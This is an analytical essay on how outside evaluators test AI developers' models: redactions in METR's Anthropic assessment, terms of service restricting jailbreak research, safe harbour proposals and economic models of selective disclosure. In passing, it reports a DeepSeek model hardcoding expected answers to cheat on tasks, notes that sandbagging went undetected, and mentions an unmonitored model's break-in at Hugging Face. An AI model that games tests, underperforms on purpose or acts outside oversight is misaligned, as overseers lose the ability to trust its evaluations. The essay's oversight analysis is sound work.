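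The agreements also let any company withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information. All four named companies evidently stayed. If a fifth had joined, read a damaging private report and left, the public would not know. There is no sign that this happened, but the option is most useful to the company with the worst results. The option could also give a company some leverage over redactions, since an evaluator that objects too strongly might lose a participant.

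METR openly acknowledges such pressures. It offered the silent exit partly to maintain good working relationships, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions for the same reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Any careful researcher might drop a weak claim, but the lack of comparisons is a greater loss because a regulator with limited staff would want to know which of the four companies to examine first.

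### The speed of research at Anthropic

The largest redactions came in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

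METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, employee surveys, and data on staffing and training compute (the computing power used for training). Anthropic also shared forecasts of a future model's results. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

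METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team, but not all, agreed. The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

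| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Different assumptions produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. The published evidence is therefore compatible with almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling.

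Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It writes that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

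*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats the redactions as a sign that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to make. This is plausible because METR's overall judgement is a little higher than the published benchmark analyses, so the redacted evidence may have made a very small acceleration seem less likely. But METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different figure.

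METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders would need detailed figures on compute and algorithms to test either claim. News coverage tends to omit such qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the result applied only to well-specified tasks.

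Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work. A developer can block a check like this without a right to redact, because it can stop supplying the data. But METR was able to report the change, so overseers at least know that nobody outside Anthropic has verified the split.

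METR disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The three METR publications differ in several respects.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Report on four developers | Research speed at Anthropic |
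|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's control over the text | OpenAI had to approve the post | Each company approved the release of its own information, but not the report | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Other ways to prevent a finding | Block risk conclusions that depended on non-public information | Withdraw silently | Decline requests for data |
| What METR reported about the effects | No changes to conclusions or tone | No unmarked redaction that was important to the conclusions | A majority of the most informative evidence removed |

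The amount a developer redacts is a poor measure of its openness. Anthropic redacted a lot partly because it had shown METR a lot of sensitive material. A developer that gives an evaluator nothing sensitive has nothing to redact, and the resulting report can look fully transparent. The November assessment gave the public important information that METR could hardly have established from outside, but mostly as expert judgement.

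### Two versions of the August risk report

The assessment also showed how a developer can describe the same evidence differently in public and in private. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026. The report ran to 186 pages and rated the risk from automated research as low, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

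Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

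The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the line. A doubling in the speed of progress is part of the company's threshold for automated research. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the estimate is 1.97, the chance that the true value is above 2 is

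1 − Φ((2 − 1.97)/0.2) = 1 − Φ(0.15) ≈ 0.44

If the estimate is 1.5, the same calculation gives about 0.6%. An overseer would treat a 44% chance very differently from a 0.6% chance, yet "not yet twice as fast" accurately summarizes both estimates. Anthropic believed its figure was probably too high, which would lower the 44%, but not to a negligible level.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using the private evidence. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report would have given an overseer little reason to suspect this.

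The threshold also affects who checks the redactions, because crossing it triggers an outside review of a heavily redacted report. In a close case, Anthropic's interpretation of figures the public can't see therefore helps determine whether it must show those figures to anyone. In the August case, METR saw the private version because Anthropic had agreed to a broader assessment.

METR's later estimate of a doubling doesn't show whether Anthropic has now crossed the threshold, because the definition compares the current speed with the speed the company would expect without significant help from AI. If the earlier speed was 1, the current speed is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the speed without AI would be 1.2, and the ratio would be only about 1.7 (2/1.2). With a current speed of 3 and the same 80% share, the ratio would be about 2.1 (3/1.4). This rough calculation ignores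 any help AI already gave in the earlier period, and counting that help would raise both ratios.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. To check this, outsiders would need more precise figures for the current speed of progress and AI's share of it. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress are among the evidence most likely to help.

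### What the companies promised and what they asked for

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that both companies had meanwhile sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

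The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Another person, who knew about earlier dealings, told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. This can lead to arguments and redactions.

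Both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, according to the two sources. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. A company may ask for more in a negotiation than it expects to get, so these demands are weaker evidence than a signed contract would be.

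The companies' replies confirm some of the controls. Anthropic said the account did not describe all its work with evaluators, and that those it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications. But new evaluators need Anthropic's approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

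Anthropic's rule for newcomers has some logic, since an inexperienced evaluator is more likely to misread a result or reveal a secret by accident. But Anthropic could comment on misreadings and redact secrets without having a veto. The rule also gives Anthropic the most control over newcomers, who have the least experience of standing up to the company.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis under this arrangement, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. This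 is a real improvement on the veto METR had agreed to before the announcement, which covered the misalignment review it published five days later.

Whether Anthropic has kept Amodei's promise depends on what counts as a key finding. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in the November assessment, so Anthropic kept the promise if only those conclusions count. But METR also wrote, in a summary that Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic had redacted some of the "key findings" that most informed those conclusions. Someone who heard the promise in September could reasonably have expected to read those findings.

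### Trade secrets and evidence of risk

Developers have a good case for some kind of confidentiality review. METR considers it "very reasonable" for them to check that an evaluator's report does not accidentally reveal sensitive intellectual property. It also sees value in developers being able to share technical details with outsiders who will keep them confidential. If evaluators could publish anything they saw, developers would probably show them much less, and the public might get neither the evidence nor the evaluators' conclusions.

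Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. The first reason is easier to accept for information such as a working way around a safeguard, because the public can understand that the safeguard failed without learning how to defeat it. An overseer, however, may need details of compute and training to judge the risk. For example, METR had to examine how fast training compute was growing before it could rule out that growth as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. But a rival could use the same figures to work out how Anthropic trains its models.

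Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the November redactions. Brinsa reports that he acknowledged they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The latter concern is also a safety argument, because if very fast AI progress is dangerous, publishing advice on how to speed it up could add to the danger.

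These redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. They could still ask whether a rounded figure or a range would have let readers test the argument without helping rivals much. That may be impossible for some of the evidence, since METR found that a few redactions were hard even to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed.

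Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that society cannot yet rely on an evaluator's verdict alone. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify. Investors can often trust a financial auditor without seeing the invoices because auditors follow established public rules. AI evaluators have no comparable rules, so other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes and develop better methods.

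This argument is strong for questions like the speed of AI research, where METR's own team disagreed and the result changed with the analysis. It is weaker for simple factual checks, such as whether a developer ran a promised test. A competent evaluator could answer that with a yes or no, and readers would lose little if the details stayed private.

Anthropic has also withheld evidence from a legislature on trade-secret grounds. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to the company about the redactions in METR's assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said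 that the information was commercially sensitive and that releasing it risked accelerating other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

White called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The letter did not offer the committee a confidential reading, which would have exposed the information to far fewer people than publication would. The committee currently has only the public, redacted text.

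## Research without the developer's permission

Researchers who have not signed a confidentiality agreement can publish without showing the developer a draft. Anyone with a customer account can question a released model and report its answers, and the company has no right to redact the report. But the terms of service that customers accept restrict some of the tests that would reveal the most about a model's safeguards.

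### What a customer can find out

Outsiders with ordinary access have found serious weaknesses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists studies in which researchers got past safeguards by writing in languages with little training text, by using persuasion, or by retraining a model through the developer's service. These tests are realistic because an attacker could open the same kind of account and try the same methods.

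Results are harder to explain than to get. When a request fails, a filter may have caught it, the model may have declined, or the app may have cut off the answer, and a customer often can't tell which.

What researchers can test also depends on whether they use the consumer app or the API, the paid connection through which software sends prompts to a model. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), which deals with chatbots that give health advice, compares the two. Researchers can easily automate tests through the API, but they may miss behaviour that depends on the account's memory or on safeguards built into the app. Automating the app usually breaks the company's rules. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT but not the API, forbid users to extract output automatically, and companies also use bot detection and rate limits to prevent it. This makes it difficult to test a large sample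 on the product that patients use.

A developer can also change a model in the middle of a study. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests in January and 78 of 100 similar ones in March. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But the researcher cannot tell whether the developer retrained the model, edited its hidden instructions or loosened a filter. OpenAI's terms commit it to notifying consumers before it discontinues a service, but not before it changes a model. Nobody outside the company can repeat the January test once the developer has retired that version.

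Customers usually can't see the full chain of thought either. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a safety bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. These flaws include output that reveals proprietary information related to a model's reasoning (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI would therefore treat a customer's extraction of such text as a leak to fix, whereas METR could read GPT-5's reasoning under an agreement with the company.

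Cost also limits this research. UK AISI's software engineering test could use up to 15 billion tokens for one model, which would cost $75,000 at an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens.

### What the terms forbid

To test a safeguard, a researcher has to try to get past it, for example with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training). Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Terms of Use*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (the current version of xAI's policy) all restrict such attempts.

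| Developer | What users may not do | Stated exception |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bypass guardrails, for example by jailbreaking | Prior authorisation from Anthropic |
| Google | Try to bypass features that block harmful content | Google may allow exceptions, for example for science |
| OpenAI | Bypass protective measures or safety mitigations | None in the consumer terms |
| SpaceXSI | Circumvent safeguards | Membership of an official red team, or written consent |

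Anthropic's policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. ConductAtlas also describes Google's exception. Google's rule itself comes from an April 2025 version of its terms.

Anthropic's consumer terms also include a broader clause forbidding conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover an accurate study that embarrasses the company. Anthropic may never apply the clause that way, but a cautious university lawyer would notice the possibility.

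Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared five developers' terms as they stood in November 2025. They concluded that the terms would prohibit research on breaching guardrails, despite its importance, and that some restrictions also affect ordinary social science. Anthropic, for example, forbids using its models to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link to a process for requesting approval. They propose a standard addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. They compared only the wording of the terms, which developers may enforce loosely.

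### Suspensions and lawsuits

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But they knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of Reid Southen, an artist who had shown that its model reproduced copyrighted images. Without refunds, such suspensions quickly cost the account holder hundreds of dollars.

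Southen is also a co-author of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most other cases to protect the researchers' identities, so outsiders cannot check how common such suspensions are. The proposal also draws on informal discussions among people who had chosen to do this work, so it leaves out anyone the terms had deterred entirely. Some of those who carried on said the terms led them to study milder attacks or to share sensitive findings only with close contacts.

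A lawsuit would be worse than a suspension but seems less likely. In the United States, a developer could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues take their examples mainly from traditional security research, but they also cite OpenAI's argument in a copyright case that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT.

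The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not bring criminal charges over good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop a company from suing. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, warns that the policy also doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

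### The safe harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by some of the same authors.

Under the legal part of the proposal, the developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research, treat it as authorised under the computer fraud law and waive any terms of service that forbid it. Under the technical part, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal and reinstate accounts it had wrongly suspended. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the results might hurt the company.

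Researchers would accept duties in return. They would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and stop testing if they came across other people's data. The developer could not be the only judge of whether they had followed these rules. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith, which would let a company withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked.

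Under this design, protection depends on how researchers behave, and they do not need the developer's approval first. Anthropic and SpaceXSI still require advance permission for attempts to get past safeguards, so they can choose who does this research and reject questions they do not want studied.

Developers have adopted only parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. The Stanford brief reported in February 2025 that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection.

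In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research, grants limited exemptions from its terms and supports researchers if somebody else sues them. HackerOne (2026) listed Anthropic among its customers but did not name any company that had adopted the safe harbour.

OpenAI's safety bug bounty covers some failures that a traditional security programme might reject. For instance, researchers can report an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. But jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and researchers must apply to join. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities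 but asks them to coordinate the timing.

These protections work best for flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs, and they offer much less to someone who wants to test whether a model will help make a weapon.

### Telling a tester from an attacker

Developers have difficulty telling researchers from criminals, because a researcher testing whether a model will help grow a virus may type the same words as a criminal who wants to grow one. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Researchers probably held very few of them, but staff could hardly have examined each case closely.

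Automatic exemptions for researchers would be risky. Suppose 10,000 accounts try to jailbreak a model and 100 of them belong to researchers. If a detector correctly identifies 90% of the researchers' accounts but misclassifies 5% of the rest, it would exempt 90 researchers' accounts and 495 others. About 85% of the exempted accounts would not belong to researchers.

Checking people's identity would work better than guessing who they are from their prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits could vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Such vetting would fail if developers accepted only a few friendly partners. In that case, letting suspended researchers appeal to an independent body might help more.

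The difficulty is a weaker argument against the legal promise. A court can later examine whether someone reported a flaw responsibly or used it to cause harm, and the promise doesn't protect a criminal who ignores the rules. The developer can also keep all its filters on while promising not to sue people who test them.

### The developers' own programmes

Some developers help outside researchers with money, mentoring or deeper access. The Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers* compared seven developers in July 2025.

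| Developer | Public weights | Credit for safety researchers | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None listed | $1,000, sometimes more | Fellowships and mentors; employee-level access for one outside researcher |
| DeepSeek | Frontier model | None found | None found |
| Google DeepMind | Less capable model (Gemma 3) | None listed | Mentors |
| Meta | Frontier model | None found | None found |
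| OpenAI | None listed | Up to $1,000 | One mentor; a public service for retraining models |
| xAI | Less capable model (Grok-1) | None found | None found |
| Zhipu AI | Frontier model | None found | None found |

The credits pay for tests but do not permit any that Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard usage policies prohibit. At the price assumed earlier, $1,000 would cover only six of the 500 full-length runs in UK AISI's software engineering test.

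Parts of the comparison are now out of date. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss, and Anthropic lets people apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. These programs could remove an obstacle for some researchers, but Anthropic sets the eligibility criteria. OpenAI also has a network of outside testers selected through applications. It commissions their work and can decide who gets which task, and some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

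*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined the access programmes that a group of African projects had used. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, so researchers had to apply again for each project or when their credit ran out. None of the commercial programmes published its rules on what researchers may publish. Private contracts might contain better terms, but applicants can't know that in advance. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes.

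### What open weights allow

Researchers don't need these programmes if the developer publishes the weights. They can download the model and run it themselves, or rent it from a hosting company. Once they have downloaded a copy, the developer cannot suspend their access to it, change it without their knowledge or retire it. The copy also gives them white-box access and the full chain of thought.

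Developers keep some legal control through licences. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, ended a user's right to the model if the user relied on its output in intellectual property litigation. But enforcing a licence against people who already have the file would be much harder for a developer than closing an account.

METR has shown how much outsiders can learn this way. *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) and *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describe METR's tests of two DeepSeek models, which it ran on another company's servers in February and March 2025. In June, METR published results for six models from DeepSeek and Qwen, again without involving the developers. It ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks, using the same basic method as for American models so that the time horizons were comparable.

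| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer version (Anthropic) | October 2024 | 29 minutes | 13 to 58 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 minutes | 11 to 42 minutes |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 46 to 169 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 minutes | 13 to 64 minutes |

DeepSeek's newest model performed about as well as an Anthropic model that was seven months older. The confidence intervals are wide, but METR reached a useful conclusion about how far DeepSeek lagged without asking the company for anything. METR's published data list usage costs of only about $190 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, although staff time probably cost much more.

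METR also used an AI monitor to flag runs for suspected cheating. Staff who read the transcripts confirmed 15 attempts by DeepSeek-R1-0528, mostly crude ones such as writing the expected answers directly into the code. No attempt earned a perfect score.

The tests had weaknesses that DeepSeek's cooperation might have reduced. METR spent only about one working day on elicitation for each model, and its set-up could not reliably detect a model that underperformed on purpose. DeepSeek could have supplied its own test results or advice on how to get the best performance. METR could in principle have made up for some of this by spending more time, because nobody could withdraw the models.

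METR has rarely evaluated a model without the developer's involvement. Of the 15 model evaluations it lists, only the three on DeepSeek and Qwen models were done this way, and all three date from the first half of 2025.

The availability of weights can also skew which models researchers study. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that most outside testing focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run without risking an account, and on OpenAI's widely used products. A flaw in an open model may not exist in a closed product with different training and filters. An overseer could therefore have strong evidence about an open model that few people use and very little about a closed one with millions of users.

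Developers also decide whether and when to publish weights, and for which versions. No customer could have examined the model behind the Hugging Face break-in or discovered that nobody was monitoring it. If OpenAI published that model's weights today, researchers could test whether it was capable of such an attack, but they would still need OpenAI's records to learn what it had done inside the company.

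## What an overseer can conclude from tests the developer chose

The developer has usually influenced the question, set-up, choice of evaluators and published text before an overseer reads a test result. An overseer who knows this can give less weight to a favourable result, but cannot recover evidence that nobody collected. Economists have studied the same problem in courts, shops and stock markets, and their simplest models show how much a careful decision-maker can lose even if nobody lies.

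### Persuasion by choice of test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, but must report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. The judge still convicts 60% of defendants if the prosecutor chooses the design that wins the most convictions.

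The same arithmetic applies to AI models. Suppose 60 of every 100 new models are dangerous, nobody can tell which ones without a test, and an overseer allows a release if the chance of danger is at most 50%. A real limit for catastrophic harm would be far lower, but 50% keeps the sums easy. Without a test, the overseer blocks all 100 models, because each has a 60% chance of being dangerous. With a perfect test, the overseer can allow the 40 safe ones and block the rest.

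The developer would get more models cleared with a less accurate test. If all 40 safe models pass, along with 40 of the 60 dangerous ones, the overseer can work out that half of the models that passed are dangerous. That is just within the limit, so the overseer clears all 80.

| Test | Models cleared | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 |
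| The developer's choice | 80 | 40 | 0 |

An overseer with a 50% limit considers releasing a dangerous model as bad as blocking a safe one. By that standard, the developer's test doesn't help the overseer, who makes 40 mistakes with or without it. With the test, though, the developer can release 80 models instead of none.

The developer never deceived the overseer, who correctly believes that a model that passes has a 50% chance of being dangerous and that a model that fails is certainly dangerous. Weighted by how often models pass and fail, these beliefs average to the share of dangerous models at the start: 80% × 50% + 20% × 100% = 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rational belief places no other constraint on the party who designs the test. More suspicion would not help the overseer, because the test produced no information that separates the 40 safe models from the 40 dangerous ones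 that also passed.

The developer doesn't have to know which models are dangerous either, since both sides start with the same information. It may not even intend the result, because weak elicitation also produces this kind of error. A model that can't hack will fail a hacking task however hard the testers try, but a model that can hack may also fail if they give it poor tools or too few tokens. Most of the errors then make dangerous models look safe, and a team could end up with such a test by running out of time.

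A stricter limit helps a great deal in this model. If a share *d* of models is dangerous and the overseer's limit *t* is below *d*, the largest share that the developer can get cleared is

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *t*)

With *d* = 0.6, this is 80% for a limit of 50%, about 44% for a limit of 10%, and 40.4% for a limit of 1%. If the overseer is very strict, the developer gains almost nothing from a lax test, so it may as well choose a good one.

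To enforce a strict limit, the overseer has to know how often dangerous models pass the test. An overseer who believes that a third of dangerous models pass, when two thirds do, could put the chance that a passing model is dangerous at 33% when it is really 50%. In medicine, researchers can estimate such error rates by trying a test on patients whose condition they already know. Nobody has a large collection of frontier models whose danger is known, so for most AI tests the error rate is a guess.

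Even a good test can be less informative if the developer reports only which side of a threshold the model fell on. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019), DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz study sellers who choose and pay for tests of their own goods. They conclude that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market, and that a higher standard for certification can produce better information. Safety frameworks differ from product certificates, but reporting only whether a threshold was crossed has the same drawback. Readers of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, learned that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, but not how close the estimate was to that threshold.

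### When silence counts as bad news

The prosecutor has to report whatever the investigation finds, but developers can often keep a result private. Under certain conditions this leaves the overseer no worse off, because the overseer can assume that a withheld result was unfavorable to the developer.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can be vague about the number but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. A seller who promises nothing presumably has an empty box. Sellers who expect buyers to reason this way will state the exact number.

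*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for any interested party that selects facts for a decision-maker, and gave a regulated company and its regulator as an example. The decision-maker's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the interested party's best response is full disclosure. Suppose an overseer knows that five developers have all run the same biology test, and assumes the worst about any missing score. The developer with the second-worst score will publish it to avoid being taken for the worst, and those with better scores have even more reason to publish.

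In practice, people seem to be too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which one player chose whether to reveal information to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the players who had to guess what was withheld were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. An overseer of AI developers rarely gets such feedback, because unpublished test results may never come out.

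Milgrom also pointed out that the result holds only if the buyer can check both each of the seller's statements and the claim that the seller has reported everything. The argument fails if the seller could be withholding any number of facts and the buyer can't find out how many.

Readers also have limited time. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the seller reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer then assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests whose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, where a high score means a safe model, and reports only the best five. Those five will average about 86, although the average of all 20 is around 50. An overseer who knows there were 20 tests can correct for this fairly well, but one who thinks there were only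 five will assume that 86 is the average of every test the developer ran.

### Silence from a developer that may not have tested

Unlike the apple seller, who always knows how many apples are in the box, a developer may not know whether its model is dangerous. Dye (1985, *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price without harming the business. Part of the answer is that managers with bad forecasts can stay silent because investors can't tell them from managers who have no forecast.

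Suppose 30 of 100 models are dangerous. Developers test 60 of the 100, chosen at random, with a perfect test. On average, 18 of the 60 are dangerous and 42 are safe, and the developers publish only the 42 safe results. The other 58 models are silent cases: the 18 that failed and the 40 that nobody tested, 12 of which are also dangerous. So 30 of the 58 silent cases, or about 52%, are dangerous.

In this case, a developer's silence raises the probability that its model is dangerous from 30% to 52%. But an overseer who treated silence as proof of danger would wrongly block 28 safe models. What the overseer should conclude from silence depends heavily on how many models the developers tested.

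| Models tested | Good results published | Silent cases | Share of silent cases that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 100% |
| 90 | 63 | 37 | 81% |
| 60 | 42 | 58 | 52% |
| 20 | 14 | 86 | 35% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 30% |

When every developer tests, Grossman's argument holds, and an overseer can infer from a developer's silence that the result was bad. As testing becomes rarer, silence becomes weaker evidence of a bad result, so bad results are easier to hide. If developers tested only 50 models, 46% of the models with no reported result would be dangerous. An overseer who accepts up to a 50% chance of danger would then release all of them, including 15 that their developers knew were dangerous.

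The calculation assumes that developers choose models for testing at random. If they tend to avoid testing models that worry them, a silent case is more likely to be dangerous than the table shows. For instance, if only 10 of the 60 tested models were dangerous, there would be 50 silent cases, 60% of them dangerous. A developer might also skip a test because it is short of staff or because the model is a minor update, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason applies.

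The overseer could solve most of this problem by learning which models the developers had tested, even without the scores. The 58 silent cases would then divide into 18 that are certainly dangerous and 40 with the ordinary 30% risk. The fact that a test took place is also much less sensitive than its contents, but developers seldom publish a full list of the tests they have started.

The same uncertainty affects the early 2026 report on four developers, because METR let companies withdraw from it silently. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI also have safety frameworks but don't appear in the report, and an overseer shouldn't conclude anything from their absence.

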